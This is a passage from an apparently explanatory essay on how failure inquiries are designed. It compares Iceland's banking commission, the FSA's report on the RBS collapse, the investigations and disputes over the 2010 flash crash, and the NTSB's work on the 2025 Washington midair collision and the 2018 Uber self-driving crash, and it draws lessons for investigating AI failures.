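It also criticizes the commission for holding its hearings in private, having immunity from lawsuits, and giving people only 10 or 11 days to answer accusations it had spent thirteen months preparing. Haarde seems to have had slightly longer, since the European court says the commission notified him on 8 February 2010 and he replied on the 24th. The replies led the commission to drop five of the twelve people it had warned of a possible negligence finding.

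The book's best argument is that blaming the collapse on the banks' size is like saying that glass breaks because it is breakable. Scotland and Switzerland had even larger banking sectors for their size, and these survived because someone lent to them. The US Federal Reserve supplied dollars to the Scandinavian central banks but refused Iceland. Britain supported its other banks but closed one owned by Kaupthing, and it froze Landsbanki's assets under an anti-terrorism law. The commission's explanation was more informative than the glass comparison suggests, since the commission argued that the banks had grown too large for anyone in Iceland to rescue. But the collapse also depended on foreign governments declining to help, and an inquiry set up to find negligence in Iceland was likely to pay less attention to their decisions.

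### From 298 words to a full report

When the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) failed in October 2008, the British government put in £45.5 billion. The following spring the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks, began to investigate whether anyone had broken its rules. According to MPA's *FSA closes investigation of RBS*, the FSA announced in December 2010 that RBS had made a series of bad decisions, above all the purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The FSA had settled with one executive, Johnny Cameron, in June 2010, and it took no further action against RBS's leaders.

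The whole statement was 298 words long. The FSA's chairman, Lord Turner, thought that a full report "would add little, if anything, to our understanding of what went wrong". Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the House of Commons Treasury Committee, wrote to him demanding more. Tyrie later said in City AM's *MP triumphs as watchdog is set to publish and be damned* that the FSA had "brushed off" the public. By 15 December Turner had agreed to explain the decision and to report on why RBS had failed, including the FSA's part in the failure.

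The Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) was published a year later and is about 450 pages long. It shows why the original investigation could not have explained the failure. Investigators had chosen three areas where they thought charges were most likely to succeed, and a bad business decision is not an offence unless it was clearly unreasonable at the time. The new report put the legal analysis in a separate part and took "the approach of the historian" in the rest.

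It also tried to separate three kinds of mistake. Some decisions looked wrong only because something unlikely then happened. Others relied on assumptions that most banks and regulators shared. The rest were poor even at the time, because people ignored available information or were biased towards growth. Investigators of an AI failure could use the same categories to judge a company's decision to release a system.

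The report describes how RBS bought ABN AMRO after receiving "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information from the Dutch bank. Its attempts to get more non-public information mostly failed. This was normal for a hostile takeover, which is partly why the FSA's lawyers thought they would lose a case about it. By the report's estimate, RBS could not have launched the bid under the international capital rules agreed after the crisis. Those rules would require a bank like RBS to hold capital of at least 9.5% of its risk-weighted assets or face limits on dividends. By the same definition, RBS had about 2% at the end of 2007.

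The FSA criticized itself for putting too few people on the big banks, giving little priority to whether they had enough ready cash, and failing to challenge RBS's decisions. In 2005 its previous chairman had assured Prime Minister Tony Blair that it used only a fraction of the staff American regulators would use on banks of that size.

The FSA also excused its approach as a reflection of beliefs held around the world and political demands for "light touch" regulation. These excuses were probably true, but they were also convenient. Turner had become chairman only weeks before RBS failed, so most of the criticism fell on his predecessors. The excuse about politics also suited the new government, because Labour had been in power at the time. A Press Association story on MoneySavingExpert, *'Failings at the top caused RBS demise'* (2011), put "the last government's light-touch regulatory regime"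 in its opening sentence. The Treasury Committee's *FSA should have intervened in RBS takeover of ABN AMRO* (2012) called the failures a serious indictment of the FSA's leaders, regardless of the political pressures. The FSA's report did not examine the Treasury or the Bank of England, and a year later the committee was still asking the Bank for a comprehensive review of its own performance.

### What the outside reviewers changed

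Because the FSA was reporting on itself, the Treasury Committee appointed two reviewers in May 2011, with the FSA's agreement. They were Bill Knight, a lawyer, and Sir David Walker, a former banker. They had full access to the review team and its evidence, could ask the team to pursue further documents, and had help from legal and accounting experts. They had to tell the committee whether the report was a fair and balanced summary of the evidence. The FSA had good reason to listen to them, because they also had to say which of their suggestions it had ignored, according to a Reuters story in Business Recorder.

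Mortgage Solutions' *TSC advisers pressured FSA to scrutinise role in RBS failure* (2011) lists five areas where the advisers pressed for changes to the FSA's draft. Three concerned the FSA's own conduct, where one would expect a regulator's draft to be thin. The advisers wanted a fuller account of how far the FSA's board had set or endorsed its policies before the crisis, and of how it had responded to the ABN AMRO deal. They also wanted the FSA to explain why it had focused its enforcement investigation where it did. The other two concerned RBS's board and its chief executive, Fred Goodwin.

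People criticised in the report could also comment on a draft. The Herald reported that Goodwin's lawyers used this right to get the FSA to remove a suggestion that he lacked the experience to run an international bank. Knight, an outsider who had seen both versions, told the Treasury Committee that the change was fair, so the public did not have to rely on the FSA alone for that judgement.

The reviewers could not remove the legal limits on publication. Unlike Iceland's commission, the FSA needed consent from RBS and some individuals to use their confidential information. RBS consented but said this did not mean it accepted the report's conclusions. The FSA never released the underlying reports by its accountants, PricewaterhouseCoopers. An investigator who needed an AI company's permission to publish the company's internal records would be in the same position as the FSA.

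### Did the design matter?

Iceland's commission had advantages that no statute could give an American one. All three big banks had failed and the state controlled them, so they could hardly stall as Goldman Sachs had. Iceland was also so small that the 147 people who gave formal hearings and the 183 others the commission met amounted to about one in every thousand Icelanders. Haarde's defender complains that the commission cost €4.9 million at 2022 prices, which is far more per head than the US Congress spent.

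The Independence Party stood to gain from denial, although a common version of this objection says no party did. Haarde and Mathiesen were members, and Oddsson had led the party before Haarde. They could have blamed Britain and the Federal Reserve. If party leaders had chosen the commission's members, the Independence Party could easily have appointed someone to write a dissent making that argument. In that respect the choice of members probably did matter, although one example cannot show how much.

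Iceland's small size also caused problems, because the commission's members inevitably knew people involved. Gunnarsson's son had lost his job at Landsbanki in the collapse, and Benediktsdóttir's father had been the bank's chief legal officer until it fired him in 2003. In VoxEU's *Iceland's special investigation*, a supporter of an international commission recalls fearing the worst when the government refused to appoint one, but he found that the report confirmed in detail what many had suspected.

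The RBS report is better evidence that design matters, because so much else stayed the same. Turner chaired the FSA in both December 2010 and December 2011, and much of the evidence had already been collected by the first date, when he thought a 298-word statement was enough. The main changes were that parliament demanded an explanation and sent people to check it. The effects of these two changes cannot be fully separated, since a regulator under that much pressure might have written a decent report without reviewers. But the reviewers identified five specific areas, three of which the FSA could easily have left vague.

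The Treasury Committee used the same method for the FSA's report on HBOS, another bank that failed in 2008, as it announced in *Specialists to review FSA report into HBOS*.

Years later, the barrister Andrew Green checked a summary by the FSA's successor, the FCA, of a report on how RBS's restructuring unit treated struggling small businesses. According to HuffPost's *FCA Summary Of Report Into RBS Restructuring Unit 'Fair And Balanced'*, he judged the summary fair but noted that it left out some information about how much the unit's managers had known.

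## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the dispute over which algorithm caused it

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The banking crisis had taken years to develop, but the flash crash was over within half an hour, and computers had time-stamped nearly every trade. Two regulators published a detailed explanation less than five months later. Critics disputed it at once, and in 2015 one of the regulators charged a trader the explanation had not mentioned.

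### What happened that afternoon

Investors who want to bet on the whole US stock market, or protect themselves against a fall, can trade a futures contract called the E-mini. Its value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. On 6 May 2010, each contract was worth about $55,000 and traded only on a Chicago exchange owned by CME Group. Buyers and sellers post their prices in an electronic list called the order book, and a trade happens when somebody accepts a price already on the list. If a seller uses up all the offers to buy at one price, the next sale has to be at a lower one.

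Prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge the shares it owned. The steepest fall began at about 2:42 pm. The E-mini lost nearly 5% in the next three and a half minutes, according to Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*. Traders who look for price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. At their lowest, the main indexes were 9–10% below where they had opened.

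By 2:45:28 pm the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, and by 2:55 pm it had returned to its level before the crash.

Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. CME Group noted that Procter & Gamble reached its low at 2:47:15 pm, nearly two minutes after the pause. Small investors had often left stop-loss orders with their brokers, which sell a share automatically if it falls to a chosen price. These orders arrived when hardly anyone was buying. Some were filled at "stub quotes", extreme placeholder prices that dealers posted without expecting to trade at them. Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and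 was back near $40 within four minutes, while Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000.

Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled these trades, but a sale at 55% below the 2:40 price stood, and the investor bore the loss.

### The official explanation

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. Their staffs published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and a joint final report on 1 October 2010 (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*).

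The staffs put most emphasis on how the mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, carried out its sale. Its algorithm aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". By 2:45 pm it had sold about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts.

The staffs also described the role of high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to buy and sell, often many times a second, and seldom hold much for long. These firms bought some of the fund's contracts at first, then tried to get rid of them. With few other buyers, they began selling to one another, which the staffs called a "hot-potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 pm they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

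Trading among fast traders mattered because the fund's algorithm sold more when volume rose, on the assumption that the market could then absorb more selling. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the algorithm tries to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders pass those contracts back and forth and the volume doubles, the algorithm doubles its selling to 1,800, even though no new investors are buying. The interaction between the programs can cause this even when each one follows its instructions correctly.

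Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, summed up the report by saying that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). That was a fair reading, because the staffs had also described nervous markets and thin buying before the big order arrived. Much of the later argument was about the order and left out these conditions.

### The exchange's objection

CME Group, which owned the market where the staffs said the trouble had started, objected the same day. CME Group (2010) said the fund's contracts made up only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded on 6 May, and under 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. It added that the fund sold more than half of these contracts while prices were rising. It called the order legitimate and said its markets had "functioned properly".

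CME's figures fit the official account. If the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 pm, it sold the other 40,000 or so afterwards, which is more than half. Comparing the order with total volume is a weak argument, because the total includes all the contracts that fast traders were passing back and forth. A better comparison is with the number of contracts that somebody had to buy and keep. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reports that while prices were falling, investors who were reducing their positions sold 33,944 more contracts than investors who were building them up bought. The fund's algorithm sold about 35,000 in the same period, which was a tiny share of the day's trading but about as large as the whole gap between these sellers and buyers.

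CME's point about the three and a half minutes of steepest decline is stronger. If the fund made less than 5% of sales in that period, its selling then can't fully explain the decline. The market must already have been fragile by 2:42 pm, which the official account attributes to ten minutes of earlier selling and the withdrawal of buyers. That explanation is plausible but harder to demonstrate than the size of an order.

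The exchange also had an interest in the answer, and its later statements were less careful. When the Sarao case became public in 2015, CME Group (2015) said that it and the regulators had concluded that "the Flash Crash was not caused by the futures market", although the regulators' staffs had said that the triggering event happened there. The FIA Principal Traders Group (2010), which represents firms that trade with their own money, many of them at high speed, welcomed the official report and praised its thoroughness. The group's members could be fairly comfortable with the report's explanation, which began with a mutual fund's order.

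### What the fast traders did

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues tested part of this claim with confidential records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, covering more than 15,000 accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day while holding very little, and classified the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. On the three earlier days, these accounts did about 34% of all trading.

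The researchers measured how the fast traders' holdings moved with prices from second to second on normal days, then checked whether the relationship changed as prices collapsed. They found no significant change, but the slower intermediaries, which they called market makers, did behave differently. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed the fund's order.

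This is good evidence that the fast traders did not suddenly switch strategy, but it does not show that they were harmless. On normal days they often took the last contracts on offer at a price just before it moved. They did about 34% of the active buying at the best available price overall, but nearly 58% of it in the last 100 contracts before the price rose. Their behaviour on 6 May was similar. This may do little damage while others keep posting offers, but a lot when they stop. Shortly before the five-second pause, the fast traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts and prices fell further, although Kirilenko and colleagues do not claim that one caused the other. Investigators who looked only for abnormal behaviour, whether in a trading program or an AI system, could miss such a cause.

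The study is also not fully independent of the official report. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators' staffs had relied partly on an early draft of the paper. Agreement between the two should therefore not count as separate confirmation. The researchers submitted the paper to a journal in December 2010, and the journal accepted it in June 2016.

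### Was there a warning?

Another dispute was whether anyone could have seen the crash coming. *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* (Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara, 2011) applied a measure called VPIN, or "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading", to the hours before the crash. The measure is based on the idea that firms which stand ready to buy and sell lose money when their customers know more than they do. Lopsided trading is a sign of this danger, and if trading becomes lopsided enough, the firms may leave the market.

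To calculate VPIN, an analyst divides trading into batches of equal volume, however long each batch takes. If buyers started 700 of the 1,000 single-contract trades in a batch and sellers started 300, the imbalance is 400, or 40%. VPIN is the average imbalance over recent batches. Easley and his colleagues found unusually high readings before the crash and suggested that the measure could warn of trouble.

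Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disagreed. In their own calculations, VPIN reached its record high after the crash and predicted short-term price swings poorly (Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*). They argued that the way the measure is built tends to make it rise with trading volume and price movements. After controlling for current volume and volatility, Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) found that VPIN added nothing to forecasts. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, accusing them of attacking "a methodology we do not advocate".

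Much of the disagreement was over which trades count as buying. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so an analyst has to work out which side started it. Easley and his colleagues had devised a method that classifies trades in bulk, and argued in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012) that it suited fast markets better than the standard methods. Andersen and Bondarenko showed that VPIN's behaviour depends strongly on the choice of classification method. The exchange's confidential records mark which side accepted the other's price, but they might not settle the matter, because a well-informed trader can also post an offer and wait for someone to accept it.

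Andersen and Bondarenko's criticism seems more convincing, since a warning measure should work better than simply watching volume and volatility. But neither side's result would identify what caused the crash. VPIN could have been useless as a warning even if lopsided trading did drive buyers away, and a successful warning would not have shown whose orders were responsible.

### The trader in London

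On 21 April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis on his own account in London. In a complaint unsealed that day, the CFTC (2015) said he had made over $40 million from E-minis since April 2010. It accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel.

Sarao had modified an ordinary trading program to place four to six very large sell orders at once, each at a different price. The program kept moving the orders so that they stayed at least three or four price steps from the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to fill them. If the apparent increase in selling pushed the price down, Sarao could profit from the fall and then cancel the orders.

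Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million in the CFTC's separate civil case. In the settlement, described in the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted using the program for over four hours on 6 May. Its orders made up 20–29% of all sell offers in the order book and were worth roughly $170–200 million. The program changed these orders more than 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. Prosecutors later asked the judge for leniency because Sarao had helped them identify other market cheats, and in January 2020 he received a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

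The authorities alleged much less against Sarao than newspapers did when they called him the man who caused the flash crash. The CFTC said he contributed to an imbalance in the order book, which contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. The criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, described the imbalance as one cause "among other factors". His guilty plea is strong evidence that he spoofed but much weaker evidence of what the spoofing did, because a defendant negotiating for a lighter sentence has little reason to dispute its effect on the market.

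Aldrich and colleagues reconstructed the E-mini's order book to the millisecond and measured what usually happened to prices when sell orders piled up several steps away from the best offer. The book did become very lopsided in the hour before the crash, as the CFTC said, but imbalances that far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They concluded that Sarao's orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash, and that the fund's order together with the market's condition explained it well enough.

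The timing also counts somewhat against the CFTC's case. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40 pm, just before the steepest part of the fall, and removing fake sell orders should, if anything, have supported prices. But the orders might already have driven other traders out of the market. Aldrich and colleagues admitted that they could not rule this out. They did not have the code of that day's trading programs, so they could not check whether any of them reacted to orders far from the current price, let alone simulate the afternoon without Sarao.

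They also found a delay that no one had been looking for. Reports of trades in a big fund that tracks the S&P 500 were reaching the market later and later, starting at about the time the crash did. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label the reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices on their screens. If so, the five-second pause may have done less to end the crash than CME and the regulators said. Aldrich and colleagues called this idea preliminary, since frantic trading could just as well have caused the delays.

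### Which claims can be true together

Most of these explanations can be true together. The fund's algorithm may have started the collapse, the fast traders may have made it worse by behaving as they always did, and both effects may have depended on a shortage of buyers. Sarao may have committed a serious crime that made little difference to the crash. CME can be right that the fund's order was legal and of a common type, because that affects who is to blame, not whether the crash would have happened without the order.

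Some of the claims also directly contradicted each other. VPIN cannot have set its record both before and after the crash if everyone calculates it the same way. The futures market cannot have been where the crash was triggered and also have played no causal role. The accounts also disagreed about whether Sarao's spoofing was necessary for the crash. The evidence favours Aldrich and colleagues' view that it was not, mainly because his orders were about a twentieth of the size of the fund's and almost none of them traded. Their paper was a draft, though, and its simulation shows only that the causes given in the official explanation could have produced a crash like this one.

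The basic facts about the fund's order took time to establish. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the algorithm had only posted offers and waited for other traders to accept them. If so, it would have put much less pressure on the market. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen later obtained records from Waddell & Reed and found that about half of the orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. Kirilenko and colleagues report both claims. Only the fund's own records could settle this, and it was lucky that the fund shared them with academics.

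### Names without orders, orders without names

The researchers disagreed partly because they used different records. Kirilenko and colleagues could see which account was behind every trade, but not the orders that people cancelled. Aldrich and colleagues bought data that showed the order book changing but didn't identify who had placed the orders. Sarao's program would have been almost invisible in the first set of records, where it appeared as 81 contracts out of 5.7 million. In the second set, it appeared as a large number of sell orders that couldn't be linked to an account.

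The CFTC could get both kinds of record from a single exchange. The SEC had a much harder task because shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, each with its own records. An order could pass through several of them without an identifier that linked its steps or named the customer, so the SEC had to ask the firms and piece their answers together. This may be one reason the official account is much more detailed on futures than on shares, although E-mini prices do normally move before share prices.

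Outside researchers then lost some of their access to market data. CME complained that the CFTC was sharing sensitive data with academics, and the complaint appears to have led the agency to close its research programme, according to GlobalCapital's *CME Prompts CFTC To Close Research Program*. Zwirb noted with alarm in *CFTC OIG Reports to Congress* that the CFTC's inspector general found the agency had ended long-term research, barred the publication of finished work and cut two-thirds of the economists attached to its chief economist's office. CME had publicly disputed the official explanation, and its complaint made it harder for anyone else to check who was right, although traders do have a legitimate interest in keeping their strategies secret.

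### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In response, in July 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a single database of orders called the Consolidated Audit Trail. The database would track every order in shares and share options from the moment a customer placed it to its execution or cancellation, and identify the customer. With such a record, investigators could have found both the large seller and the spoofer without asking dozens of firms for files.

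The SEC did not approve the exchanges' plan until November 2016. The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019 after it missed deadlines, and brokers began sending in data in June 2020, ten years after the crash. Brokers and exchanges fought over who should pay for the project. Privacy campaigners objected to a government database of ordinary people's investments, and plaintiffs in a 2024 lawsuit argued that it was an unconstitutional search. The SEC dropped the requirement to report individual customers' names, addresses and birth years in early 2025. That July a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 funding scheme, which had let the exchanges pass the whole cost on to brokers.

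*SEC Eyes Direct Control of Consolidated Audit Trail* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the SEC was considering running the database itself, after the brokers' trade group SIFMA and FINRA had asked for changes to its funding and oversight. On 20 November Newsroom America reported a formal proposal to rescind Rule 613. The SEC would take over the system from the 29 exchanges and associations now responsible for it, and Congress would pay for it (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). Exchanges and brokers would still report substantially the same information. SIFMA, whose members would no longer have to fund the database, supported the proposal in *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (Traders Magazine, 2026).

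The public can comment on the proposed change until 25 January 2027, so the old rule was still in force in early December 2026. The change would end the dispute between brokers and exchanges over the database's cost, but the database would then depend on Congress for funding. The change would also put the SEC in charge of the main evidence about any crash in which its own rules were at issue.

Neither version would fill the database's most obvious gap, which is futures. The database covers shares and options, according to *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* (Doherty, 2026). Futures, which the CFTC regulates, are not in it, so a search would find neither the 75,000 E-minis nor Sarao's orders.

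## The National Transportation Safety Board and attempts to copy it

The two agencies that explained the flash crash also regulated the markets in which it happened. Congress separated those two jobs in American transport in 1974. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not regulate, and its reputation is good enough that people have proposed similar agencies for finance, computer security and, more recently, AI.

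### How the board investigates

The board began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. Congress removed it from the department in 1974, reasoning that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" of other agencies, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, so investigators inside it would often have had to criticise their own colleagues. The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three can come from one party.

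By law, the board's investigation takes priority over those of other agencies, unless the attorney general decides that the crash was probably a deliberate crime. Investigators can take the wreckage and the flight recorders, enter premises and issue subpoenas. They don't first need votes from both parties, as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission sometimes did.

The board employed 416 people in September 2025 and takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). With so few staff, it borrows experts from the organisations involved. After a plane crash, the airline, the manufacturer, the unions and the FAA can each become a "party" to the investigation and send engineers or pilots, but not lawyers or insurers, to work in teams led by the board's staff. Parties help establish the facts and can submit their own view of the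 cause, but they have no part in the board's analysis or vote. Companies want to take part because they learn quickly whether their other planes have the same fault.

Parties also agree not to talk publicly about the evidence, and the board enforces this. It removed Tesla as a party in 2018 after the company published its own account of a fatal crash during the investigation (Tesla said it had already withdrawn). In 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after an executive discussed a case with reporters. The rule makes it harder for a company to do what the Federal Reserve did with Lehman, which was to get its explanation accepted before anyone could check it.

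The board's staff put their factual reports, interviews and data in a public docket, usually before the board decides on the cause. The members then debate the staff's draft in a public meeting. At the meeting on the 2025 midair collision near Washington, the chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that members and staff were discussing the draft together for the first time (Homendy (2026), in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision*). Outsiders can therefore compare the conclusions with the evidence on the day the board adopts them, whereas they had to wait years to do so after Lehman's bankruptcy.

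The board's formal conclusion is the "probable cause", which explains why the accident happened without deciding who is legally liable. Federal law bars the board's report from being used as evidence in a civil suit for damages, although lawyers can use the investigators' factual reports. Companies therefore have less reason to dispute the analysis, though a damaging report can still lose them customers and help opposing lawyers find evidence.

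### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter hit an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The next day President Trump suggested at a press conference that diversity policies in FAA hiring were to blame. When a reporter asked how he could know that, he said he had "common sense". A day later he posted that the helicopter had been flying too high. Others blamed a shortage of air traffic controllers, because one controller had been handling both helicopters and planes.

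The board took almost a year to reach its conclusions, but in March 2025, before it had finished, it recommended closing part of the helicopter route whenever planes were using the runway involved.

Investigators could work out what each person had heard because they had recordings from both ends of the radio link. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) reports that, about two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet was "circling" to land on a different runway. The helicopter's recorder did not pick up that word. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter had pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "pass behind that". If investigators had had only the tower's recording, the crew would have appeared to ignore two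 clear warnings. An investigator who had only one company's log of a conversation between two AI agents could be misled in the same way.

Trump was right about the altitude. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, on a part of the route where the limit was 200. But an instrument error had probably led the Army pilots to think they were 100 feet lower than they were, according to Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C.* (2026). The board blamed the Army for not making its pilots aware that their altimeters could be that far off.

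The evidence from the tower counted against both of the popular explanations. The board found that all the controllers on duty were certified and qualified. It also found that the tower had enough staff that night, although fewer than its target, and that the supervisor could have given the helicopters to a second controller but did not. The controller had up to 12 aircraft to watch, and there were 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes. He had relied on the helicopter crew's assurance that they could see the jet, which was normal practice at that airport. The board explained his mistakes by his workload and by a routine that had always worked before. Neither has much to do with how the FAA hired him, although someone could still argue that its standards for controllers were too low.

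Most of the evidence against the FAA predated the accident. Claims Journal's *'Systemic' Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026) reports that investigators found thousands of earlier times when planes and helicopters came too close near the airport. After a near miss in the same place in 2013, a working group advised the FAA to move or remove the helicopter route, but the FAA did not do so.

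In January 2026 the board's statement of probable cause began with the FAA's decision to place the route so close to a runway approach and its failures to review the route and act on advice. The board also named as causes the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the overloaded tower team and the Army's failure over altimeters. It listed the limits of the warning systems on both aircraft among the contributing factors (NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*).

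The order of this list is partly a matter of judgement. Homendy has said that the collision would not have happened if both aircraft had had ADS-B In, a system that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). If so, its absence passes the counterfactual test as well as anything in the probable cause does, but the board classed it as a contributing factor. The board has no formula for telling causes from contributing factors, and it does not estimate how much each one contributed. Hennessey and his fellow dissenters complained that the financial crisis commission's long list did not show which items mattered most, and they could have made the same complaint about the board.

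### Did the findings settle the dispute?

The board's findings largely settled the argument over causes. The government had already admitted in a lawsuit in December 2025 that the Army crew and the controller had been negligent. Congress then worked from the board's account. The Senate had passed one safety bill unanimously in December, and the House passed a rival bill by 396 votes to 10 in April 2026. Votes like these would be hard to imagine on the causes of the 2008 crisis.

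The findings did not settle what to do. The board made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, but nobody has to follow them. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* that in September the board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses "unacceptable". It gives this rating when an agency disagrees, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long. The FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, which the board had been recommending since long before the collision, and Homendy asked how many more decades it would take.

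The board also lobbied Congress. In February it told House leaders that their bill, as first drafted, left out many of its recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In (NTSB, 2026). Negotiators agreed in November to require it on civilian aircraft but were still arguing about military ones, according to *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026). On 7 December they announced a compromise that covered both, with an exception for high-security missions. Congress had not yet voted on it.

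Recipients eventually carry out most of the board's recommendations. The board puts the share at 82% of the more than 13,000 it has closed. This figure is slightly inflated because it excludes open recommendations, even those a regulator has ignored for ten years. Still, the board's public ratings put some pressure on agencies. The financial crisis commission ceased to exist soon after it reported, so it could not follow up on anything.

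### Members the president can fire

Trump removed Alvin Brown, the board's Democratic vice chair, in May 2025, while the collision investigation was under way. In March 2026 he removed Todd Inman, a Republican who had been the board's lead member at the scene. The White House cited reports of drinking on the job, harassment of staff and missed meetings. Inman denied all of this and called his removal a "political hit job" (Funk (2026), in *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'*).

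Brown sued, arguing that the law allowed the president to remove him only for good cause. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that the president could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission despite a similar protection (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). A federal judge then upheld Brown's removal (Moore, 2026, *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim*).

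No good evidence shows that the removals changed any finding. Eight months after Brown's removal, the board met and blamed two parts of the executive branch for the collision. Inman took part in that meeting and kept his seat for another five weeks. But the members' independence now depends more on the president's restraint than on the law. The staff, the docket and the public meetings give some protection, because a member who wanted to shield an agency would have to do it in front of people who had read the evidence.

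The board's reliance on its parties is an older weakness. A RAND study that the board commissioned in the late 1990s warned that companies facing huge lawsuits had a conflict of interest when they helped investigate themselves, and recommended using more independent experts. Parties also can't supply records they never made. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The board found that four bolts had been missing since the plane left the factory, where workers had opened the panel without creating the required record. The cockpit recording was also lost, because the device kept only the last two hours and nobody had switched it off in time.

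### The death in Tempe

The board's investigation of a crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the closest it has come to investigating an AI failure. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The board's 2019 report reconstructed the software's behaviour from the car's data. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching between classifications several times. With each switch it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a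 crosswalk. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but took no action for another second, because Uber had added a delay to stop the car from braking for false alarms.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash 20 times with that braking switched on, varying how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber ran the recorded data through a revised version of its software, which recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake in good time. These replays are much better counterfactual evidence than anyone has had about Lehman, although each company ran its own test and had an interest in the result.

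Vasquez had spent about a third of the drive looking down. The board concluded that a television programme streaming on her phone had distracted her. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and was looking at work messages on another phone.

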